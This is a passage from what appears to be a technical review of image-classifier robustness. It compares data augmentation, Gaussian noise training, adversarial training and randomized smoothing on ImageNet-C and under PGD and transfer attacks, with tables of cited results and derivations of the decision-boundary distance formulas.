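Augmentation improves accuracy on corrupted images more than adversarial training does. AugMix reaches 50.77% on ImageNet-C, while adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 reaches 38.82%, slightly below the standard model. The adversarially trained model has the highest accuracy under attack in the set, at 66.39%. Both methods raise accuracy on ImageNet-R by about five points.

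Some of the improvement under attack may come from better training in general. Torchvision V2, a training recipe from the makers of the PyTorch library, has no augmentation designed for corruptions. It still more than doubles the standard model's accuracy under attack, to 39.90%, about the same as DeepAugment and AugMix combined. It also has the highest clean accuracy of the 48 networks. Nine other modern recipes, from the timm library, score between 23.32% and 36.11% under attack. AugMix and DeepAugment, used separately, fall in the middle of that range.

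In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of individual parts of such recipes. Weight averaging, which combines the network's weights from several points in training, raised the robustness of one convolutional network from 19.6 to 24.2 at the same budget of 0.5/255, under a variant of PGD with momentum. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of the correct label, also helped against most attacks. Both are common in modern recipes, so AugMix and DeepAugment should be compared with a well-trained standard model as well as the original one.

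Changing the architecture can have a similar effect. Tang and colleagues compared two convolutional networks of almost the same size and clean accuracy, trained in the same way. At 0.5/255, PGD failed on 36.6% of images for one network and 23.7% for the other. This 13-point difference is nearly as large as the one between AugMix and the standard ResNet-50, which keep 40% and 24% of their correct answers.

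In the same study, AugMix and mixup made networks less robust "in most cases". Tang and colleagues trained several architectures with and without each method, keeping all other settings the same. They counted an image as robust only if none of a set of attacks, including AutoAttack, fooled the network. The smallest L-infinity budget was again 0.5/255.

This seriously challenges the AugMix gain that Gavrikov and Keuper found, but does not refute it. Tang and colleagues' AugMix training was much less effective, raising ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score only from 41.4 to 44.3, while the released network gained almost ten points. Their summary also covers two augmentation methods and several architectures, so it does not establish how AugMix affects a ResNet-50. Either the weaker training or the stronger set of attacks could explain the difference.

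### Rank correlations between benchmarks

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested whether networks that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the networks rather than their scores. With n networks and no ties, the coefficient is

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where dᵢ is the difference between network i's ranks on the two benchmarks. A network that ranks third on corruptions and tenth under attack has a difference of 7. The coefficient is 1 if the order is the same on both benchmarks, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. To test for significance, they shuffled the data many times and counted how often chance alone produced a larger coefficient.

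Across all 48 networks, accuracy under attack had no significant correlation with most other benchmarks. Clean accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the other benchmarks, excluding the attack and a test on stylised images. These results could suggest that corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are unrelated.

However, the full set includes adversarially trained networks, which have the best scores under attack but mediocre or poor scores on corruptions. Including them can hide a relationship among the other networks. For the 34 networks without adversarial training (including the one with a training budget of zero), the published scores give a rank correlation with accuracy under attack of about 0.68 for ImageNet-C accuracy and about 0.70 for ImageNet-R accuracy. The correlation for clean accuracy is lower, at about 0.49, so general quality probably explains only part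 of the relationship.

Among networks without adversarial training, those that handle corruptions and renditions well also tend to withstand very small attacks better. Many of the 34 networks are closely related, such as the nine timm recipes, which weakens the evidence. PixMix is a clear exception to the trend, ranking fifth of the 34 on ImageNet-C but 22nd under attack. Another is the network trained on noisy images, which ranks 21st on ImageNet-C but second under attack.

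The results give little support to the idea that relying less on texture makes a network more robust to attack. The SIN-only network, which classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, had the lowest accuracy under attack of all 48 networks. The torchvision V2 network classified by shape only 17% of the time, compared with 21% for the standard model, but was more than twice as accurate under attack. Across the networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between how often a network classified by shape and its accuracy under attack.

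One pair of networks from the same earlier project does fit the texture explanation. One was trained to favour shape and the other to favour texture. The shape network scored 25.18% under attack and the texture network 16.83%, although their measured preferences for shape differed only slightly (28% and 20%). Reducing reliance on texture might therefore help in some forms of training, but it is not enough on its own.

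### An attack with very large steps

The attack's settings are a weakness in all these results. Gavrikov and Keuper report a step size of 2/255, four times the budget of 0.5/255. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the usual step size for this type of attack was 0.15 times the budget, which would be 0.075/255 here.

A step this large always leaves the permitted range, wherever it starts. The projection then returns each pixel value to the edge of the range. Unless a gradient is exactly zero or a value reaches black or white, every step therefore simplifies to

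$$x^{(k+1)}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x^{(k)}),y)\big),$$

where x is the original image. The attack can only ever raise or lower each pixel value by the full budget, and never by an amount in between.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 out of 255 and the loss is highest at 100.2. The first step goes to 102, which the projection reduces to 100.5. The gradient there points down, so the next step goes to 98.5, and the projection raises it to 99.5. The gradient now points up, so the value returns to 100.5. The attack can repeat this for all 40 steps without getting closer to 100.2. With a step size of 0.075, the value would settle close to 100.2.

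This is still a stronger attack than FGSM because it recalculates the gradient at each step. The large steps may not weaken it much if the loss is almost linear over such a small range, because the highest loss is then at the edge of the budget. But if the loss is curved, the attack may miss adversarial examples that smaller steps would find. Tang and colleagues list poor step sizes among the failures that AutoAttack's adaptive versions of PGD overcome.

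The reported accuracies are therefore upper bounds, possibly loose ones. The ranking could also change, since the large steps may miss more adversarial examples on some networks than on others. The 35-point gap between AugMix and adversarial training at 1/255 is much less likely to disappear than the one- or two-point differences between some of the augmented networks.

AutoAttack could settle much of this uncertainty, but there are no known AutoAttack results for the released AugMix, DeepAugment, SIN or NoisyMix networks. Mao and colleagues had AutoAttack and most of these networks available but did not run the attack on them. Their perturbation budget of 4/255 would almost certainly have reduced the accuracy of all the augmented networks to about zero.

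### Perturbations made for another network

An attacker without access to a network can attack it with perturbations computed on another. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, made perturbations using standard ResNet-50s and tested them on released ResNet-50s trained in other ways. Each perturbation was meant to make the network choose a particular wrong class. The table shows how often this worked for their method and for TTP, the strongest earlier method in their comparison.

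| Network under attack | TTP, 16/255 | Zhao and colleagues, 16/255 | TTP, 32/255 | Zhao and colleagues, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 73.09% | 90.09% | 78.66% | 94.26% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 87.40% | 95.57% | 91.27% | 97.53% |
| SIN only | 30.17% | 65.36% | 41.52% | 81.71% |
| Adversarial, L2 0.1 | 45.40% | 67.13% | 75.97% | 92.19% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 1/255 | 0.56% | 0.85% | 16.35% | 22.84% |

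AugMix and combined training on SIN and ImageNet provide very little protection at these budgets, which are at least 32 times as large as the one in Gavrikov and Keuper's test. Without access to the AugMix network, an attacker can make it choose a particular wrong class for nine out of ten photographs. The same method succeeded on 93.85% of photographs against a standard ResNet-152 at 16/255. Adversarial training at 1/255 blocks almost all of these attacks at 16/255 and most of them at 32/255.

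The SIN-only network does better than AugMix here, although it did much worse under direct attack. This is probably because it differs more from the networks used to make the perturbations. Its final training stage included no ordinary photographs, so it may respond to different patterns, and perturbations designed to fool standard networks may not fool it. Its resistance to transferred perturbations therefore doesn't show that it has few adversarial examples. The success rates count only attacks that produce the chosen wrong class, so an attack counted as a failure may still have made the network choose a different wrong class.

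### Later studies of the released networks

Two later studies reused most of this collection but did not attack the networks. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, tested which layers matter most in 50 ResNet-50s. They replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random values and measured how much the predictions changed on 10,000 clean photographs.

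Adversarial training made the early layers more important, and the effect grew with the training budget. Augmentation had a smaller effect and consistently increased importance only for some of the deepest layers. PixMix was an exception and made nearly every layer more important. Augmentation and adversarial training may therefore produce robustness in different ways, which would fit their different strengths on corruptions and attacks. This evidence is indirect, because a layer's importance on clean photographs may not show what protects the network from an attack. Gavrikov and colleagues left adversarial images to future work.

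In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 methods for detecting images from outside the training classes on 56 ResNet-50s, including models trained with AugMix, NoisyMix, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix. They found that modern training recipes can change the scale and spread of a network's logits. Large logits can mask gradients, so a new attack on these networks should include the DLR loss as well as cross-entropy.

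## Gaussian noise augmentation in theory and under attack

Gaussian noise augmentation adds an independent random number to every pixel value of a training image. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Theory predicts a benefit under attack more clearly for noise than for any other augmentation, because a simple formula links a classifier's errors on noisy images to the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The same formula suggests that the benefit should be small.

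### From errors in noise to the nearest boundary

Ford and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Suppose a correctly classified image lies at an L2 distance d from this boundary. Noise δ moves the image in all n pixel directions at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary can change the label. That movement is ν·δ, where ν is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, written as a vector of length 1. It is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is also normal with standard deviation s, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image crosses the boundary when this movement exceeds d, which happens with probability

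$$m = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-m).$$

The table applies this formula to noise with s = 0.1.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the boundary only a third farther away. The noise is far longer than any of these distances, with a typical length of s√n, or about 39 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph and 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary, so it doesn't push the image across. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies of a photograph and still misclassify it after a change about 170 times shorter than the noise.

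L-infinity attacks on large images can exploit a nearby boundary especially well. When ν spreads evenly over all the pixel values, the attacker can point the whole L2 length of the change straight at a flat boundary. That length is about 3.0 for an ImageNet photograph at 2/255. Even heavy noise with s = 0.5 crosses a boundary that far away in only about one in a billion noisy copies. An ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested in noise with s = 0.4 misclassified 34.8% of the noisy test photographs. Error rates differ between photographs, but noise training would have to remove almost all errors on noisy copies to protect them at 2/255.

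### What curvature changes

The decision boundaries of real networks are curved, and the direction of the curve affects how often noise causes errors. If the boundary wraps around the image, noise crosses it in many directions and causes more errors than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance. If the misclassified region is a narrow bulge pointing at the image, noise almost never lands in it, but an attacker can still reach it. In that case, noise augmentation could remove nearly all errors under noise without moving the adversarial example farther from the image.

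Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat a decision boundary must be for the linear analysis to hold. If the boundary is flat enough and an attacker can only combine k randomly chosen directions in an n-dimensional input space, the shortest successful change is about √(n/k) times as long as it would be without that restriction. With a single random direction, the factor is √n, or about 388 for an ImageNet photograph. When k is 1% of n, the factor is only 10, so a change that is mostly random can still be small and harmful.

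They tested this on four standard networks with 1,000 images each. At 1% of the directions, the changes were on average 4% to 10% longer than the flat-boundary prediction. This is good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat at that scale, but weaker evidence for fully random noise, because the theorem requires flatter boundaries as k shrinks and these averages don't cover anything below 1% of the directions.

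Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied noise whose total length does not grow with the size of the image. If an image lies at a distance ε from a flat boundary and the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius r, the probability of an error is at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

This bound shrinks exponentially with n. For r = 10ε, it is about one in ten million on a CIFAR-10 image and below 10⁻³⁰⁰ on an ImageNet photograph. (With Gaussian noise of fixed s, the length grows with √n and the dependence on n cancels out, which is why n does not appear in the formula for d.)

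In their experiments, an attack fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 94.2% of ImageNet photographs. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these photographs, up to ten times as large as the adversarial change. None of the random changes caused an error on 97.5% of these photographs. Networks that separated two CIFAR-10 classes were less stable. At least one random change caused an error on about 41% of the images where the attack had succeeded.

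Both error rates are far higher than the bound allows for a flat boundary. A curved boundary could explain this, as could an attack that failed to find the shortest adversarial change. On CIFAR-10, overstating the distance by about 60% would be enough to explain the gap. The experiments strongly support the claim that random tests miss adversarial examples, but they do not confirm the exact formula.

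The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a share m of an image's noisy copies wrong, and m is less than half, then at least half of the copies lie within sΦ⁻¹(1 − m) of an error. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance from noisy copies to the nearest error for five networks and found it close to this limit. Unlike the flat-boundary formula, the inequality concerns distances from noisy copies rather than from the clean image. It also sets only an upper limit. A classifier with many errors in noise must have errors close to the noisy copies, but removing some of those errors raises the limit without necessarily moving the boundary away.

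### Measured distances to the boundary

To compare the formula with real networks, Ford and colleagues estimated the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies of each test image are misclassified, and the L2 distance from the image to the nearest error that PGD could find. With a flat boundary, the distance is 2.33 times the noise level. Most images came close to this ratio, in both standard networks and networks trained on noise.

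Noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level and the distance on average, though noise training had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was furthest from the line, with boundaries further away than its errors in noise would suggest. Ford and colleagues concluded that training on noise "moderately improves adversarial robustness".

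The formula can estimate the distance to one class of error fairly well and still be a poor guide to an image's overall robustness. In one of their examples, they added noise with s = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur.

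Handwritten digits are a clearer exception, showing that a network can be highly robust to attack without having low error in noise. An adversarially trained network that resists small L-infinity changes to digits had 78.2% accuracy in Gaussian noise with s = 0.3, against 96.9% for a standard network. An adversarially trained network can resist small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

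Training on noise did not eliminate errors on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with s = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. For about 40% of the test images, another network trained and tested with s = 0.1 misclassified at least 0.1% of noisy copies. If the decision boundaries were flat, each of those images would have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.31, well below the usual budget of 0.5.

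Results on other corruptions were mixed. Training with noise of up to 0.1 raised average CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 76.3% to 81.2%, but noise of up to 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%. On images with the most severe contrast reduction, the milder noise lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 19.36%, a much larger drop than adversarial training causes.

### Random and worst-case changes within one budget

Gaussian noise is usually much larger than an adversarial perturbation, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of direction. Robey and colleagues separated these effects by drawing random perturbations from the same range as the attacker's, which was within 8/255 in L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10. They tested ordinary augmentation with these perturbations and their own method, probabilistically robust learning, which draws several perturbations for each image and trains on the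 ones with the highest loss.

| Training | Clean | Random changes | Images with at most 1% random errors | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Random changes | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

Ordinary augmentation had almost no effect even on robustness to random changes, so its failure against PGD is unsurprising. But the probabilistically robust network lost almost no accuracy under random changes, and PGD still fooled it on more than 99% of images.

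The flat-boundary formula predicts something like this. Random changes within 8/255 have a standard deviation of about 0.018 per pixel value. A 1% error rate under these changes implies that the boundary is about 0.04 away, while the attacker can move the image by up to 1.7. Even a much lower error rate would not make a visible difference at this budget, although it might at a much smaller one.

Sutton and colleagues also trained their two-class CIFAR-10 networks with random noise. Even large noise did not significantly reduce the networks' susceptibility to attack, and it caused a large drop in accuracy. They measure susceptibility mainly as the share of images on which an attack succeeds, which could miss a modest increase in the distance to the decision boundary. *PDA* (2019), which proposes adding noise progressively during training, likewise reports that Gaussian noise did little for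 adversarial robustness on ImageNet as image size increased.

### Tuned noise on ImageNet

Rusak and colleagues got much better results from noise by changing how they used it. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50, adding noise to half the images in each batch and leaving the other half clean to preserve clean accuracy. They also tuned the noise level and found that a single value of s = 0.5 worked best, ahead of a mixture of five levels between 0.08 and 0.38.

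Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (from 76.1% to 75.9%). Three of the 15 corruption types are noise. On the other 12, which cover blur, weather and digital distortions, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, about half the gain on the full benchmark. In the same comparison, AugMix scored slightly lower on the full benchmark (48.3%) but higher without the noise types (50.4%).

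The training recipe clearly matters. Ford and colleagues had trained a different network, Inception v3, from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image, and gained only 3.9 points on ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues gained 8.6 points on the same type of network with half-clean batches and s = 0.5.

The best noise level also depends on image size. On CIFAR-10, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) found the best balance at s = 0.1 or 0.3, and worse results at 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. Shrinking a 224×224 photograph to 32×32 by averaging 7×7 blocks of pixels reduces noise from s = 0.5 to about 0.07.

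Rusak and colleagues then measured how much noise their networks could withstand by drawing one random noise pattern for each image and increasing its strength until the network made a mistake. They also attacked the networks with 200 steps of PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, and with DDN at an L2 budget of 0.12. DDN searches for the smallest L2 change that fools the network, shrinking the change after each success and enlarging it after each failure. Clean accuracies in the table come from the attack test and differ slightly from those above.

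| Training | Clean | Median noise length causing an error | L2 0.12 | L-infinity 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2% | 39.0 | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, s = 0.5 | 75.3% | 74.8 | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial noise training | 75.7% | 136.7 | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | – | 58.1% | 58.5% |

(Adversarial noise training is a separate method, explained below.)

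Noise training adds 7.9 points of accuracy under the L2 attack and 10.0 points under the L-infinity attack with no loss of clean accuracy, but both attacks use tiny budgets. The adversarially trained network keeps about 96% of its correct answers under both attacks, while the noise-trained one keeps 65% under L2 and 37% under L-infinity. The two networks' L2 scores are fairly close only because adversarial training lowered clean accuracy so much.

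With flat boundaries, doubling the distance to every boundary would double both the noise and the adversarial change needed to cause an error. The median noise needed nearly doubled, from 39.0 to 74.8, but the attack results imply a much smaller shift. If the standard network's accuracy falls linearly as the L2 budget grows, it reaches 49.0% at a budget of about 0.09. The noise-trained network reaches 49.0% at 0.12, a budget about 30% larger. The same calculation gives about 20% for the L-infinity attack, and assuming an exponential decline instead gives just over 40% for both attacks. Noise training therefore seems to push the boundary back mainly in the directions the noise covers, which agrees with Ford and colleagues' measurements.

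These results also cast doubt on the higher scores that Gavrikov and Keuper reported for released networks. They measured 18.39% for the standard ResNet-50 at 0.5/255, almost the same as the 18.1% here at half that budget. Robust accuracy normally falls steeply in this range, so their attack, which used very large steps, probably missed many adversarial examples. Their two best networks without adversarial training, NoisyMix and one trained on noisy images, might be less robust than they appeared, though both results fit the evidence that noise helps.

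Noise training helped more on images of handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels. At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, it raised accuracy under PGD from 55.8% to 73.6%.

### Adversarial noise training

Gaussian noise has the same distribution whatever the classifier has learnt. Rusak and colleagues replaced it with noise from a small second network, the generator, which learns to produce the most harmful noise it can. With θ for the classifier's weights, φ for the generator's and p_φ for the distribution of its noise, the objective is

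$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big]\Big].$$

The maximum is outside the average over images, unlike in ordinary adversarial training, so a single noise distribution must serve the whole dataset. The generator also treats every pixel separately, so it cannot produce patterns that span several pixels. It can vary only how the noise values at a pixel are distributed, for example many small changes or a few large ones. The noise has a fixed L2 length, so the generator cannot make it stronger.

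Training alternates between the generator and the classifier. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator and 20% has noise from earlier versions, so that the classifier stays robust to them. At regular intervals, a new generator starts from scratch, in case the old one has converged on a weak strategy.

The learnt noise is much more harmful than Gaussian noise, fooling the standard network at a median length of about 16 rather than 39.0. Training against it raised ImageNet-C accuracy to 51.1%, or 47.7% with the noise corruptions excluded, slightly better than training with tuned Gaussian noise. A version that allowed patterns up to three pixels wide, combined with stylised images, raised these figures to 52.6% and 50.6%.

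Under attack, however, adversarial noise training scored only 1.1 points higher than Gaussian noise augmentation at L2 0.12 and 0.5 points higher at L-infinity 0.001. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error almost doubled again, from 74.8 to 136.7. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that robustness to noise can keep improving while robustness to attack barely changes.

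*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats noise augmentation as training on changes drawn from a fixed distribution, and reports larger gains from optimising that distribution. The gain under attack probably depends on whether the optimised distribution can vary between images, which Rusak and colleagues' generator does not allow.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds noise to a network's activations and shapes it to match how they vary together when the input images change. Noise modelled on the response to Gaussian-noised images gave about as much robustness as noise modelled on the response to attacks. Under PGD, it did slightly worse at small budgets and slightly better at large ones. Noise modelled on the response to other natural distortions was less useful. Random noise on the input may therefore reveal some of the directions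 in which a network is sensitive, even if training on that noise alone does not make the network robust in those directions.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can provide a guarantee against every attack within a budget, but only if it is also present when the classifier is in use. In randomized smoothing, one makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each with an ordinary network f, and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues define the resulting smoothed classifier g as

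$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s^2I),$$

where the last part means independent Gaussian noise on every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. They proved that g gives the same answer for every change with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{s}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

If the runner-up receives all the remaining votes, so that p_B = 1 − p_A, this becomes R = sΦ⁻¹(p_A). Setting m = 1 − p_A gives the distance formula for a flat boundary.

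The proof relies on the fact that an attacker who changes the image by δ also shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all networks that assign a share p_A of the original noisy copies to the top class, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. The top class's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/s), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than sΦ⁻¹(p_A). With s = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.32, and a shift of 0.2 leaves the top class with at least 68% of the votes.

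This guarantee applies to the vote but not to the network f on its own. f may have an adversarial example close to the clean image, in a region so small that almost no noisy copy lands there. The region hardly affects the vote, but an attacker can target it directly when f is used alone. The flat-boundary formula is therefore a theorem for the smoothed classifier but only an approximation for a noise-trained network.

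The vote is useful only if f recognises noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f with noise augmentation at the same noise level as the vote. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so they estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false guarantee. They tested a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs.

| Noise level s | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Correct with a guarantee |
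|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These figures are lower bounds, so a stronger attack cannot reduce them, as it can accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. The radius of 3.0 covers every L-infinity change up to about 1.97/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Smoothing therefore guarantees about 12% accuracy at almost the same perturbation size at which attacks reduced the accuracy of the retrained AugMix and DeepAugment networks to almost zero.

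More noise allows a larger radius but reduces clean accuracy, to 44% at s = 1. Guaranteeing the answer for one ImageNet photograph took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds, while a prediction without a guarantee took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius that the method can guarantee, to about 3.8s even if all 100,000 agree.

Sutton and colleagues object that methods that use random noise to detect or certify robustness need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This is a strong objection to searching for adversarial examples at random, since almost every sample will miss them. It is a weaker objection to smoothing, which only has to show that adversarial examples are too rare to change the vote.

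## Why random augmentation leaves worst-case errors, and what searching for hard augmentations adds

Noise, AugMix and DeepAugment can help against very small attacks, but on ImageNet the benefit disappears before the budget reaches 2/255. There are three possible explanations. Random edits may cover too few of the changes an attacker can make. They may shift the network's reliance from some spatial frequencies to others without removing the weakness. Or training on the average loss may leave rare errors in place. The most direct test of the last explanation is to train on edits computed to mislead the network instead of random ones.

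### Coverage

AugMix applies at most three operations in each of three chains. Once it has chosen the operations, at most 12 numbers determine the altered image: up to nine strengths, two free blending weights and the number m. An attacker can choose 3,072 numbers on a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 on an ImageNet photograph, so AugMix can produce almost none of the changes available to the attacker.

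Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that coverage also matters for ordinary corruptions. They described each edit by how much it shifts the features in the last hidden layer of a standard network, averaged over a sample of images. They measured the distance from each corruption to the closest of 100,000 samples of an augmentation. They built 512 augmentation schemes from nine basic edits and trained a CIFAR-10 network on each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6. Networks therefore perform best on corruptions that resemble something in their training, even when training did not include the exact corruption.

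To test how far the gains extend, they built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They made the new set as difficult for a standard network as ImageNet-C. The last column below shows how much of each method's improvement over the standard network remains on the new corruptions.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
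| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| SIN and ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half of their improvement on the new corruptions, so they do more than imitate the benchmark. But the improvement varies widely by corruption. DeepAugment with AugMix cuts the error on single-frequency waves from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 74.3%. Five robust networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder for every robust network.

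Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, loses nearly all of its advantage. Yet ordinary noise gave some of the clearest gains under small attacks. Covering many kinds of visible corruption is evidently different from resisting an attacker, though Mintun and colleagues did not attack their networks.

Augmentation brought no gain on changes less like the training edits. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept 4,835 that four models had misclassified but people could still recognise. A baseline ResNet-50 reached 10.22% accuracy, DeepAugment 9.37%, SIN 8.81% and AugMix 8.75%, even though all three augmented models had a lower mCE than the baseline. One of the four selection models was a ResNet-50, which should, if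 anything, have put the baseline at a disadvantage.

Training on the right kind of variation did help. The same team fine-tuned a smaller ResNet on generated pictures that the four models had classified correctly, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.86%. Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs instead raised it only to 10.4%.

These results support the coverage explanation for visible changes, but coverage cannot fully explain why attacks succeed. Gaussian noise changes every pixel value independently, so in principle it can produce any change an attacker might choose. Yet models trained on it still have adversarial examples very close to the original images.

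### Spatial frequency

If standard networks fail because they rely on fine detail, training them to ignore that detail should help against both noise and attacks. Yin and colleagues tested part of this idea on CIFAR-10. They compared several kinds of training with a filter that removes high frequencies from the input. The table shows accuracy on three corruptions and on average. Shot noise is the grain that appears in low light.

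| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.26% | 67.73% | 89.97% | 82.25% | 77.28% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.69% | 92.33% | 71.94% | 57.03% | 82.92% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 82.75% | 72.63% | 77.00% | 80.95% |
| Filter removing high frequencies | 92.35% | 74.47% | 81.91% | 69.17% | 82.99% |
| AutoAugment | 96.93% | 78.34% | 94.63% | 95.26% | 86.13% |

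Noise training, adversarial training and the filter all help with shot noise but do worse on fog and contrast, which mainly alter low frequencies. On ImageNet, noise training similarly raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.92% to 69.56% but lowered it on fog from 57.15% to 47.36%. Frequency therefore explains the trade-off between corruptions well.

Frequency explains adversarial attacks less well. Perturbations against the standard network spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, and are high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, whose content is mostly low-frequency. Against the adversarially trained network, perturbations shift towards the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues argue that removing fine detail should not be expected to stop a worst-case attack, because an attacker can use whichever frequencies still work. They cite JPEG compression, which other researchers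 had proposed several times as a defence because it removes fine detail, without success.

AutoAugment also fits the frequency explanation poorly. It has the best average corruption accuracy in the table and improves on the standard network for nearly every corruption. But in the PixMix experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained with AutoAugment was slightly less accurate under attack than one trained the standard way.

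Gavrikov and Keuper measured how much their 48 ImageNet networks use low and high frequencies. They removed one or the other at four cut-off points and divided accuracy on the filtered images by clean accuracy. Adversarially trained networks could recognise almost nothing from high frequencies alone, and only they reached the highest accuracy under attack. Among the other networks, those that kept more of their accuracy on low frequencies alone tended to be more robust, though the correlation was moderate.

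The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had one of the better scores under small attacks, yet it also correctly classified some example images containing only high frequencies (fine detail) that most of the other networks got wrong. This does not fit the idea that robustness requires ignoring fine detail. These are a few chosen examples, and even the network that used high frequencies most recognised only 9% of such images on average. Still, they suggest that augmentation and adversarial training make networks robust in different ways. Augmentation seems to help a network tolerate changes in fine detail while still using it, whereas adversarial training largely stops the network from using it.

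### Averaging

The third explanation is that training minimises the average loss, which rare errors barely affect. Suppose one random distortion in 10,000 produces a loss of 5 on a photograph and all the others produce a loss of 0.050. Eliminating the rare error would lower the average loss by about 0.0005, while reducing the usual loss from 0.050 to 0.049 would lower it by about 0.001. Training will therefore favour reducing the usual loss, even though this leaves the worst-case loss on the photograph at 5.

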